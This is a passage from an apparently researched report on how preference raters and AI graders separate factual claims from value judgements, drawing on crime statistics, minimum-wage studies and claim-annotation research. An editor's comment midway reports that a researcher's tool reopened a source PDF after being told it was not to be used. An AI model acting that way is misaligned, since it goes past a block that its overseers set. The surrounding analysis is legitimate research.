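| 2022 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Between 2021 and 2022, serious violence rose by 75% in the victim survey and by about 5% in police records. Unreported crime cannot explain all of this difference, because the incidents that victims said they had reported also rose sharply. The two measures differ somewhat in coverage, since police figures include murder, robberies of businesses, and crimes against homeless people, people in institutions and children under 12, all of which the survey leaves out. The police figures for 2021 are also less reliable because the FBI changed its reporting system that year.

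Someone could cite the same government department to claim that violent crime rose by nearly a third over the whole period from 2015 to 2024, or that it hardly changed. Neither claim is a value judgment. A good answer about that period has to specify the measure used.

In 2025, the measures moved in the same direction. The FBI's violent crime rate fell from 362.9 to 327.6 per 100,000 people, according to USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026). The 9.7% fall was the largest since the bureau's national estimates began in 1936, according to Axios's *FBI: 2025 had biggest violent-crime drop in 90 years* (2026). The murder rate fell by 18.5% to 4.1 per 100,000, tying the lowest on record. Murder is a useful check because it rarely goes unreported.

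The fall was larger in the victim survey. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, estimate that serious violence fell by 25%, from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000 people. This estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with the FBI's figure of 9.7%. If the samples for the two years are treated as independent, their standard errors imply a 95% range for the fall of about 3% to 48%. The fall in total violence, which includes simple assault, was not statistically significant. Only 53% of eligible households completed interviews, and a government shutdown prevented any interviews in October and November. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, had already warned that the survey's small sample and low response rate made trends hard to judge.

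A careless comparison could even make a fall in crime look like a rise. The Bureau of Justice Statistics redesigned the questionnaire, and the new version picks up more crime. For 2024, the old version gave 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households and the new one gave 138.0. For 2025, the new version gave 111.2. An answer that compared this with the old version's 2024 figure would report a 14% increase, but the like-for-like change was a 19% fall. Both rates would be government statistics, so a rater who checked only that each number existed would miss the error.

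Crime fairly clearly fell in 2025, though experts can still argue about why and by exactly how much. Criminologist Thaddeus Johnson said in the Times Republican's *Violent, property crime victimization rates fell in 2025, federal data shows* (2026) that the agreement between sources made him more confident that crimes other than homicide had really declined.

The public has been slower to notice that crime is falling. Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans every year whether the country has more or less crime than a year earlier. In 2023, 77% said there was more. *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (Gallup, 2025) put the figure at 49%. By November 2026, 46% still said there was more crime, as Asher (2026) reports in *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, although preliminary FBI data suggested that crime was continuing to fall.

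Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who thought crime was rising fell from 90% to 35%, while among Democrats it rose from 29% to 45%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president during that period. By Asher's count, supporters of the president's party were less likely than supporters of the other party to think crime was rising in 27 of the last 32 years Gallup surveyed. Police-recorded crime fell under both presidents, so the crime trend cannot explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Some respondents may have been using the question to praise or criticise the president.

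Asher also points out that the question does not define "crime", so one person may be thinking of car break-ins and another of murder. People are also more positive about crime in places they know. In 2025, only 30% said that crime had risen in their own area. Someone who lives in a town where crime did rise may find a correct national answer implausible.

Whether crime is too high, or serious enough to justify more policing, is partly an empirical question and partly a value question. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Perception and Reality* distinguishes perceptions of whether crime has gone up or down from fear, which usually concerns one's own vulnerability. Someone who thinks crime has fallen can still be afraid without making a factual mistake. An answer that gives the murder rate should acknowledge that the rate does not determine how much danger she should tolerate.

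### Group crime rates and the speaker's motive

People judge some crime statistics by the speaker's apparent motive for citing them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) and called such statistics "forbidden base rates". A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the share of houses in a neighbourhood that catch fire in a year.

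In one experiment, people read about an insurance company deciding what to charge in neighbourhoods with different levels of risk. Some were also told that the residents of the high-risk neighbourhoods were mostly Black. Participants who were not told about race generally accepted prices based on risk. Among those who were told, liberals in particular objected to using the risk figures, although the risk was the same.

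Tetlock's explanation is that people hold some values, such as racial equality, as sacred, and think worse of anyone who even considers trading them away. They then judge the person who cites the statistic rather than the statistic itself. This can be reasonable, because speakers choose which facts to mention, and someone who brings up an ethnic group's crime rate in a conversation about school funding is probably trying to suggest something. People can also draw false conclusions from an accurate statistic, for example that most members of a group are criminals or that their ethnicity causes the crime.

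Still, group crime figures can be accurate even when someone cites them with a bad motive, and raters have a good deal to check. Arrest figures depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they choose to arrest. Victim surveys avoid this problem by asking victims to describe the offender, but victims can be mistaken and the surveys cannot cover murder. An answer might accurately report a group's share of arrests but wrongly present it as the group's share of offences. A rater who reacts only to the topic would treat this answer the same as one that distinguished arrests from offences. A rater who welcomes the insinuation about the group could reward an inflated figure.

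The value question in Tetlock's experiment was whether an insurer may charge people more because of a risk correlated with their race. Someone can accept every risk figure and still answer no. A preference record cannot capture this answer, so an objection to a use of the statistic may be recorded as a vote against stating it. If the user asked for the figure, the better response gives it with its source and limits, and states that it does not justify conclusions about individuals. If the user didn't ask, a rater can reasonably object that the figure is irrelevant.

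### What minimum wages do to jobs

In economic theory, a minimum wage can either raise or lower employment. In the simplest model, employers buy less labour when wages rise. But some employers have enough power over local wages that hiring another person means raising everyone's pay. Suppose a café employs ten people at $12 an hour and must offer $13 to attract an eleventh. It would have to pay the other ten $13 too, so the new worker would add $23 an hour to the wage bill. If she brought in $18 an hour, the café would not hire her. With a legal minimum of $13, the café would have to raise the other wages anyway, so hiring her would add only $13 and be worthwhile. With a minimum of $20, the café would again not hire her, because her wage would exceed the $18 she brought in.

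Economists mostly agree that a minimum wage's effect on employment depends on how high it is compared with local wages, and that a high enough one would eliminate jobs. They disagree about the effect of the increases that governments actually make.

The best-known study suggesting that a higher minimum wage need not reduce employment is David Card and Alan Krueger's *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994). They compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which had not. Employment in New Jersey did not fall relative to Pennsylvania. David Neumark and William Wascher later re-examined the comparison using payroll records and concluded that New Jersey's employment had fallen relative to Pennsylvania's. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), a much larger study by Cengiz, Dube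 and colleagues, examined 138 increases by US states and found that the jobs lost below each new minimum were roughly matched by extra jobs at or just above it.

On the other side, Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed the American literature in *Myth or Measurement* (2022) and found that nearly 80% of studies' preferred estimates were negative. The typical study therefore finds some job loss, but a tally of signs does not show how large the loss is, and it counts weak studies as much as strong ones. Researchers also measure different things. If an employer keeps all its staff but cuts their hours, a count of jobs does not change. Such disagreements partly explain why the Congressional Budget Office's range for a $15 minimum wage is so wide.

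In 2013 the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked a panel of prominent economists separate questions about the effects and the desirability of raising the federal minimum wage to $9. About a third agreed that the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and about a third disagreed. Only about one in ten disagreed that the benefits made the increase desirable overall, so at least two thirds of those who expected jobs to be harder to find did not reject the policy. Public polls usually ask whether people favour an increase, so they reveal less about what people think would happen to jobs.

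On other economic questions, specialists agree with each other far more than with the public. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013), Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the same panel with a sample of ordinary Americans. The share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was larger where the economists were most united. Telling people what the economists thought did little to close it. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists answered the literal question, while the public also considered whether a policy would work as promised. For example, almost all the economists thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, but someone who expects the government to waste the revenue may be reluctant to agree.

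Housing is a more recent example. In *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing*, Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija (2022) found that 30–40% of Americans expected a large increase in their region's housing stock to raise rents and prices. Most economists would expect both to fall. If raters resemble the public, a model developer who has three of them judge an answer about rents will sometimes find that the majority is wrong.

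### Three situations a rater can face

A rater first needs to know what kind of dispute a prompt raises, and small changes to the prompt can alter that. Whether violent crime rose in 2022 depends heavily on the measure, while the main measures agree that serious violence fell in 2025. Adding "too much" to a question about either year introduces a value judgement.

| Situation | Example prompt | How a rater may go wrong | What a good answer does |
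|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree and much of the public does not | Did violent crime in the US rise in 2025? | She rewards an answer that matches her impression, or one that presents rising and falling as two points of view. | It says that serious violence fell, gives the size and source, and explains why some people may have a different impression, such as a local increase. It does not become vaguer to avoid contradicting the reader. |
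| Experts disagree | Does eating less saturated fat prevent deaths from heart disease? | She rewards the most confident answer, or decides that the matter is one of opinion. | It says what researchers do agree on, gives the range of findings and explains the disagreement, including what people eat instead. It says which evidence would help to settle the question. |
| The dispute is about values but someone has phrased it as fact | Is a $15 minimum wage essential for the economy? | She treats agreement with her own politics as accuracy, or overlooks a wrong figure because the question is "just opinion". | It gives the evidence on pay, jobs and poverty, then identifies the choice that remains, such as how to weigh higher pay for many against lost jobs for some. It leaves that choice to the reader. |

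## What annotators are told about the line

Written instructions could help raters recognise whether a dispute is empirical or about values. The most careful attempts to separate checkable claims from opinions come from automated fact-checking, where researchers have people label sentences to train software to find claims that need checking. Language model developers have published much less detailed guidance on this distinction.

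### A rule for finding checkable claims

*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier projects defined factual claims differently. One excluded all opinions, while another included opinions with "social impact". *AFaCTA* defines a factual claim as any statement that explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even if it also expresses an opinion. It defines a fact much as Pew defined a factual statement, and calls a fact verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker to the evidence. It treats an opinion as a judgement drawn from facts, where a fact-checker can check the facts but not the judgement.

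Under this rule, one checkable part is enough to make a sentence a factual claim. A governor of Alaska said in a speech that people were thankful a storm had caused no loss of life. Gratitude is subjective, but official records can show whether anyone died, so the sentence counts. Without the word "explicitly", the rule would cover nearly every sentence. For example, "The pizza is delicious" assumes that pizza is a kind of food, but the speaker isn't presenting that as a fact.

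The guidelines illustrate specificity with three sentences about Birmingham. "Birmingham is small" is not verifiable because it doesn't say what Birmingham is small compared to. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is better, but a fact-checker still would not know whether to compare area or population. "Birmingham is small in population size, compared to London" makes it clear what to look up. Annotators could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a sentence contained verifiable information. Those who chose "maybe" then had to say whether the sentence leaned towards checkable fact or subjective opinion. Every sentence ended up with one of two labels, but the form also recorded the "maybe" answers.

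Ni and colleagues also discuss the sentence "MIT is one of the best universities in the world", which could express admiration or make a claim about the university's standing. They count it as verifiable because a fact-checker could consult rankings and surveys. This seems generous, since a ranking depends on how much its makers think research, teaching and reputation should matter. Adding "according to the QS ranking" solves the problem by naming the standard. Without those words, the sentence resembles "Democracy is the greatest form of government", which Pew classed as an opinion. Two teams with similar definitions could therefore label the same sentence differently, so annotators need worked examples as well as definitions.

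Ni and colleagues' rule is clearer about predictions. It counts specific predictions and claims about causes as potentially verifiable. The claim that a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment by a stated number in a stated year is both a specific prediction and a causal claim, so an annotator following the rule would call it factual. An annotator following Pew's reasoning might call it borderline.

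### "I believe" does not make a claim an opinion

"Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" is a factual claim, and it is false. Some earlier guidelines would have excluded "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" from checking because it expresses a personal opinion, so anyone could have avoided a check by adding "I believe" to a claim. Ni and colleagues object that a false claim can do harm with or without those words.

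The longer sentence makes two claims, one about the speaker's state of mind and one about a drug. The first can be true while the second is false. Language models often use similar wording, such as "some experts believe" or "many people argue". If a rater checks only whether some experts hold the belief, she could pass an answer that leaves the user with a false impression of the drug. She should also check what the answer implies about whether those experts are right.

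Verifiability is separate from check-worthiness, the term researchers use for whether a claim is worth checking. Annotators on an earlier project labeled a tweet about Italy's 2020 announcement of a national lockdown as not worth checking, although the announcement was easy to verify. They labeled as worth checking a tweet that accused Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to scare people. Ni and colleagues think evidence could not settle that accusation, because it depends on how one interprets other people's intentions. They also call Donald Trump's preference for well-done steak with ketchup unverifiable, which is harder to accept because someone who had served him could presumably confirm it.

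Whether a claim seems worth checking depends heavily on who is judging. A climate scientist may see no need to check the claim that climate change is an immediate and severe threat, while someone who distrusts climate models may think it needs checking urgently. If a developer told raters to check only "important" or "controversial" claims, each rater would probably check the ones she already doubted.

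Majer and Šnajder (2024) compared five datasets of this kind in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*. In two of them, annotators judged only check-worthiness, and their agreement was 0.47 and about 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a third, agreement was 0.70 on check-worthiness and 0.75 on whether a tweet made a factual claim. These figures only hint that check-worthiness is harder to judge, because the projects used different texts, definitions and statistics. Annotators for ClaimBuster, one of the best-known datasets, received no definition of "factual".

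### Where trained experts disagree

Ni and colleagues asked two doctoral students who knew the research on claim detection to label 816 sentences from American governors' speeches. The students worked separately, then met to settle their disagreements. Before the meetings, their agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On 140 tweets about COVID-19, it was 0.58.

The two students matched the final labels 92.8% of the time on average. If every disagreement ended with one student adopting the other's label, they disagreed on about 14% of the sentences. This is a fairly high rate for two specialists with written definitions and worked examples. Political speeches may be an especially hard test, though, because governors say a lot of things like "our roads would be the envy of the nation".

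That sentence was one of the difficult cases. The experts decided it was verifiable, because one could compare the state's roads with those elsewhere. They also accepted the claim that recent years had been "especially trying" for medical professionals, since data on workloads and stress could support it. But they rejected a claim that "evil acts" had made people feel less safe, because people define evil differently and the speaker gave no details. Surveys do ask people whether they feel safe, so it is not obvious why the experts treated this claim differently from the one about medical professionals.

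Another governor called a COVID vaccination plan "an un-American, outrageous breach of our federal law". "Un-American" and "outrageous" are judgements, but courts can decide whether the plan broke federal law. Ni and colleagues lean towards calling the sentence an unverifiable opinion, partly because the governor cited no particular law and partly because the issue is controversial. The first reason follows from their rule, but the second conflicts with it, because they define verifiability by what a sentence says, regardless of the politics around it. Although they wrote the definition themselves, they seem to have let public disagreement influence how they classified a checkable claim.

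The experts settled these cases by debating whether a statement contained enough information for a fact-checker to check it. The same question is useful for preference raters because it shifts their attention away from who agrees with the statement.

### What preference raters have been told

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes instructions OpenAI gave to raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A truthful answer contained accurate information and did not mislead the user. For example, a summary should not include invented details, and an answer should not state that Hillary Clinton had been in prison.

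Those examples involve plain errors, which a rater can recognise once she has the source text or a search engine. They do not show how to rate an answer about saturated fat that reports real trials but misleads by leaving some out, or whether "it depends on your point of view" is a truthful reply to a question about jobs. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This is sensible advice about tone and length, but a rater who is convinced that crime is rising may well prefer an assistant who doesn't contradict her.

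OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled the training data, but later asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The model was therefore trained on the choices of raters who were allowed to prefer a helpful answer over a more truthful one.

OpenAI could partly make up for gaps in its instructions through hiring. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting raters was how well they agreed with its own researchers. Raters chosen this way may share the researchers' unwritten sense of what counts as a factual matter, and may also share their blind spots. An outsider would not learn about either from reading the instructions.

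Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they had "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" to define helpfulness and harmlessness. They hoped that a large and varied dataset, together with the wisdom of the crowd, would be about as useful for the effort as a smaller dataset checked more thoroughly.

Averaging a crowd's answers can improve accuracy when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. It does not help when many people make the same mistake, as they seem to about new housing and rents. Letting raters define "helpful" also leaves them entirely responsible for sorting contested claims. Two raters could both follow the instructions even if one thinks it helpful to correct a user who has the crime trend wrong and the other thinks it more helpful to acknowledge the user's view and move on.

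Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, which are to apply the developer's judgement, supply evidence about the facts, or exercise some authority of their own. Neither company's published guidance settled which role its raters had when a claim was contested.

### How much discretion raters use

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how raters use this freedom. They took 21 principles that the organisers of an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, had supplied to start a public vote on how a chatbot should behave. These included being helpful and rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories. For each pair of answers in two preference datasets, they asked the language model GPT-4o which answer followed each principle better, or whether neither clearly did. They compared GPT-4o's judgments with the human rater's choice.

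The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs, so a rater had to favour some over others. In the rest, either no principle distinguished the answers or there was a consensus, meaning at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it. Buyl and colleagues call a rater's choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. Human raters did this 28.9% of the time in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset. In the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, they did it 14.4% of the time when giving their general preferences. A rater choosing at random would do so 50% of the time.

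"Arbitrary" may be too harsh. The raters had not been given these 21 principles and could have had good reasons that were missing from the list. The consensus was also GPT-4o's reading of the principles, and GPT-4o can misjudge an answer. When Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better answer directly, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that its judgments were consistent with each other. The human figures therefore reflect a mix of carelessness, reasonable disagreement and mistakes by GPT-4o.

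When principles conflicted, the raters of Anthropic's data most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to helpfulness and free speech, as one might expect of people judging harmlessness. Rejecting conspiracy theories is the closest of these principles to a rule about truth, and it is encouraging that raters favoured it. However, most contested empirical claims are not conspiracy theories, and someone who reliably rejects the claim that the moon landing was faked could still treat the employment effects of a minimum wage as a matter of taste.

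### The standards that developers now publish

In May 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI intended it partly as guidance for data labelers. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model was supposed to state the scientific consensus first and, if the user persisted, answer that "everyone's entitled to their own beliefs" and that it was not there to persuade anyone. This is almost the same as "agree to disagree" in Mettler and Mondak's conversation about the unemployment rate. OpenAI acknowledged that its team disagreed about the example, and hoped to define more clearly how a model should decide what is factual and when it should maintain its position.

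Later versions give more guidance. The February 2025 revision introduced the heading "Seek the truth together" (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*) and kept objectivity as the default. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that discusses a topic with several perspectives should describe the significant ones fairly, explain how much support each has, and give each attention in proportion to that support. A rater who followed this would not reward an answer for giving a fringe theory and a well-tested one equal space.

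A rater has to decide what kind of support counts. The belief that new housing raises rents has plenty of support among the public but little among economists. The Model Spec favours views backed by reliable sources, which suggests relying on the economists here. But whether a town should allow the new housing is a value question, and a fair answer has to include the residents' views. The rater has to separate the two questions before she can apply the instruction correctly.

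OpenAI revised the document again on August 18, 2026, to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). For example, a model cannot answer "Why did violent crime rise in 2025?" well without first correcting the premise. A rater who treats the crime trend as a matter of perspective may see that correction as an interruption.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as an 84-page document, addressed mainly to the model, that explains the reasons for the values Anthropic wants it to follow. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the constitution relies more on principles and less on rigid rules than the previous one. Principles can cover cases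 that nobody foresaw, but they leave more discretion to whoever applies them.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says that its models should discuss rival political positions equally thoroughly and with the same care. This standard is clear and reasonable for a value question, such as whether abortion should be legal. It is harder to apply when a political viewpoint includes a factual error. An answer can explain with equal care why people on each side hold their views about crime, and still state that the crime rate fell. But a grader who looks only for equal treatment could mark that answer down because it makes one side look worse.

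### Truth-seeking and neutrality in federal purchasing

The US government has put both aims into its rules for buying language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order with two main principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

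The two principles are compatible if someone first separates the empirical questions from the value questions. A model would then use evidence to answer whether unemployment rose and stay neutral on whether the government should spend more on the unemployed. The order makes this separation harder by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with ideology. Both terms carry political judgements, but they also involve empirical claims, which researchers can test by, for example, sending employers identical applications under different names and counting the replies. A developer who classed the whole subject as ideology might train a model to avoid reporting the results, which would conflict with the first principle.

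In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on carrying out the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order covers only models the government buys, but changes companies make to comply will probably reach their other products, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed*.

### AI graders applying the rules

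AI graders now do much of the reading of these documents. In the basic method, a developer gives a language model a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and asks which answer follows the principle better. Azar reports that Anthropic uses its new constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. OpenAI has used a similar method for safety rules, giving a grader the relevant part of the written policy and having it score the answers.

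Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that, in an earlier version of its method, the grading model "pulls one of these principles" for each comparison and sees each principle many times during training. A contested claim might therefore come up once under a principle about accuracy and once under a principle about respecting different views. The model could choose the plain answer the first time and the noncommittal one the second, and the training data would include both choices.

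AI graders also have their own priorities. Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between the answers in Anthropic's harmlessness data without giving them the 21 principles. When principles conflicted, all three models tended to favour supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views, a different order of priority from the human raters'. A grader that gives great weight to respecting non-Western views might be lenient towards an answer that recommends a traditional remedy that has failed in trials.

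The best evidence on the narrower question of whether AI graders can tell facts from opinions comes from claim detection. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each sentence in three ways. It first gave a quick yes or no on whether the sentence contained objective information. It then separated the subjective part from the objective part and reasoned about whether evidence could check the latter. Finally, it wrote an argument for each side and judged the debate twice, swapping the order of the arguments. The first two methods counted for one vote each and the two debate verdicts for half a vote each. A sentence with more than 1.5 of the three votes counted as a factual claim.

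| Sentences from the speeches | Share of all sentences | GPT-4 correct | Experts correct, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 86.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4's votes all agreed | 48.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4's votes were split | 51.2% | 74.6% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 did worse than the experts overall but better on the half of the sentences where its votes all agreed. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because the correct labels were the ones they had settled on together. A developer could accept the unanimous labels and send the rest to people.

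Asking the same question repeatedly was less informative. When GPT-4 reasoned through the quick question 11 times and reached the same answer every time, that answer was right in only 84.2% of cases, so a grader that keeps giving the same verdict may be repeating the same mistake.

More detailed instructions do not always help either. Majer and Šnajder gave models prompts ranging from a one-line question to nearly the full guidelines that human annotators had received, including definitions and examples. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses factual claims or wrongly labels other sentences as factual. On presidential debates, the guidelines raised GPT-4's score from 0.83 to 0.92. On the governors' speeches, the guidelines with the Birmingham examples lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.56.

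In the second result, GPT-4's 0.56 is well below the 0.78 that a program would have scored by labeling every sentence as factual, since 521 of the 816 sentences were factual claims. GPT-4 must have missed about half of the factual claims or more, unless it was worse than chance at picking them out. Perhaps the emphasis on specificity made it too strict. Ni and colleagues found a similar fault in the older GPT-3.5, which sometimes labeled claims as unverifiable because they lacked detail. Even when GPT-3.5's votes all agreed, about 97% of its errors were missed factual claims.

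GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well follow the same guidelines better. These tests also used single sentences, whereas an AI grader in preference training compares whole answers. But a grader that treats claims that could be checked against evidence as opinions would make the same mistake as many of the people it replaces. A developer can test for this easily before the grader is used, by giving it a few hundred sentences that experts have already labeled and counting how often it mistakes empirical claims for opinions, and how often it does the reverse.

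<!-- Note to editor: this section does not use S3 (the Claude's Constitution PDF). The researcher's note says a tool marked that document "not to be used" and not to be sought at other addresses, that the PDF was reopened after that notice, and that your confirmation was still needed. The constitution is therefore covered only through S9 and S11, and its own passages on even-handedness and clear evidence are missing. They can be added if you confirm that the document may be used. -->

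## How well raters judge truth, and what sways them

A rater who recognises a claim as empirical still has to decide whether it is true. The most direct evidence on how well people do this comes from crowdsourced fact-checking, in which researchers pay members of the public to judge news articles or politicians' statements and compare their verdicts with those of professionals. These participants know they are judging truth, whereas preference raters only have to say which answer is better and may choose it for many other reasons.

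### What looking for evidence changes

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, started with 374 news articles, 368 of which were still online when the journalists in the study rated them. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked how misleading each article was on a scale from 1 to 7. One group opened the article and rated it. A second group also searched for evidence and pasted in a link to the best they found. A third group reviewed up to four of those links instead of searching, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives. In every group, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each article.

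Four journalists also searched for evidence and rated the articles. To compare a panel with the journalists, Resnick and colleagues averaged the panel's ratings and correlated the averages with the ratings of one journalist who was not on the panel. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65, and the average of three journalists' ratings correlated with the fourth's at 0.73. The table shows how many ordinary raters it took to match these correlations.

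| | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, for political articles in one of the two collections | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
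| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Looking at evidence brought liberals and conservatives closer together, although they were already fairly close. Agreement rose clearly on political articles, where there was more room for improvement. In the other collection, made up of popular stories from mainstream and low-quality sites, the correlation rose only from 0.83 to 0.85 at most.

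Individual searching produced the best panels. About 15 people who had each done a search matched three journalists, while in the other two groups all 54 together could not. This is a little surprising, because the raters who reviewed links agreed with each other more. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who read the same few links make the same mistakes. They describe a judgement as a sum of three parts:

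judgement = truth + group offset + individual noise.

Raters in a group can share an error, called the offset, because of ideology or lack of expertise, and each person also adds noise through tiredness, distraction or personal quirks. A bigger panel averages away the noise but keeps the offset. Among people who searched, two randomly chosen raters correlated at 0.47, and two random panels of 18 at 0.94. A panel of 18 liberals and a panel of 18 conservatives correlated at only 0.88. A preference record based on one person's choice contains all of that person's noise.

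Having raters research each article need not cost more overall. Resnick and colleagues paid raters $0.50 per article to read it and $1 to read and research it, but it took fewer than half as many raters to match one journalist when they did research.

Some of the searchers' advantage may come from greater diligence to begin with, because their task had more complicated instructions and only 28% of the people assigned to it qualified, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read. The journalists are also an imperfect standard. About seven liberal searchers matched three journalists, whereas 18 conservative searchers could not match two. The liberals may have judged better or shared the journalists' leanings, and the data cannot show which. On the political articles, even the full panel of searchers did not match three journalists.

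The age of a claim probably matters too. Resnick and colleagues' raters saw articles weeks or months after publication, when corrections could have appeared. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* describes a less favourable study, which gathered 12,883 evaluations of 135 articles from ordinary people within 72 hours of publication. According to Resnick and colleagues, the majority of a crowd of 25 was right 62% of the time in that study, compared with 69% for a single journalist, but with so few articles the difference could be due to chance. A rater looking into last month's crime figures may find little except early news stories, while one looking into the minimum wage can draw on decades of research.

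### Party, ideology and liking the speaker

Raters with access to evidence can still be biased. La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020), in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, found that workers tended to trust content that matched their beliefs even when experts had marked it false. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, found that workers were more lenient towards their own party. About 73% of them used the website of PolitiFact, the fact-checker whose verdicts served as the correct answers, so most had the official verdict close at hand.

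A later experiment seems to contradict this. In the doctoral thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2023; definitive version 2025), Soprano had 302 Americans rate statements by American and Australian politicians. One hypothesis, registered before the data came in, was that people misjudge a statement's truth in the direction of their own politics, but workers' errors did not depend reliably on whether a statement came from their own side (p = 0.112, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

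The more workers liked a politician, the more they overrated the truth of that politician's statements, with a correlation of 0.25. This may partly explain why the studies conflict, since party labels don't show whether a Democrat dislikes a particular Democratic senator. The experiment was also less sensitive to party bias because a third of the 180 statements came from Australian politicians, and American workers had little reason to take sides between Labor and the Liberals.

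An earlier experiment in the thesis also suggests that party is a poor measure. Supporters of different parties did not differ significantly in how well they told true statements from false ones. But liberals did better than conservatives, and people who opposed a wall on the southern US border did better than those who wanted one. A developer who recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may therefore still have an unbalanced pool. Asking raters about the issue itself would be a better check.

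Screening for careful thinkers looks less promising. In the earlier experiment, workers who did well on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer were slightly better at separating true from false, with a correlation of 0.15. In the later experiment, Soprano found no significant relationship between puzzle scores and the size of workers' errors. Workers who believed more strongly in science tended to make slightly larger errors, the opposite of the prediction, but this appeared only when the analysis controlled for other traits.

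Workers also overestimated truthfulness in general, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true). Those who were more confident in their judgements made larger errors.

A language model's answer usually isn't attributed to a politician, but it may quote one or name the agency that produced an estimate. A rater's feelings about the Congressional Budget Office could then affect how she judges its estimate, much as feelings about a politician affected the workers in Soprano's study.

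Raters can also mean different things by "truthful". A statement can be accurate and still cherry-picked, so Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, had workers rate correctness, neutrality, precision, completeness and three other qualities separately. They found that the ratings captured independent information. An answer about saturated fat citing only the trials that support one side would score high on correctness and low on completeness. Two raters who agree on both scores could still disagree about whether the answer is truthful.

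### One adviser or two

A model's answer usually comes with an argument, and research on AI debate shows how arguments affect people's judgement. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Researchers compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one side, which is wrong about half the time.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. A debate between two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

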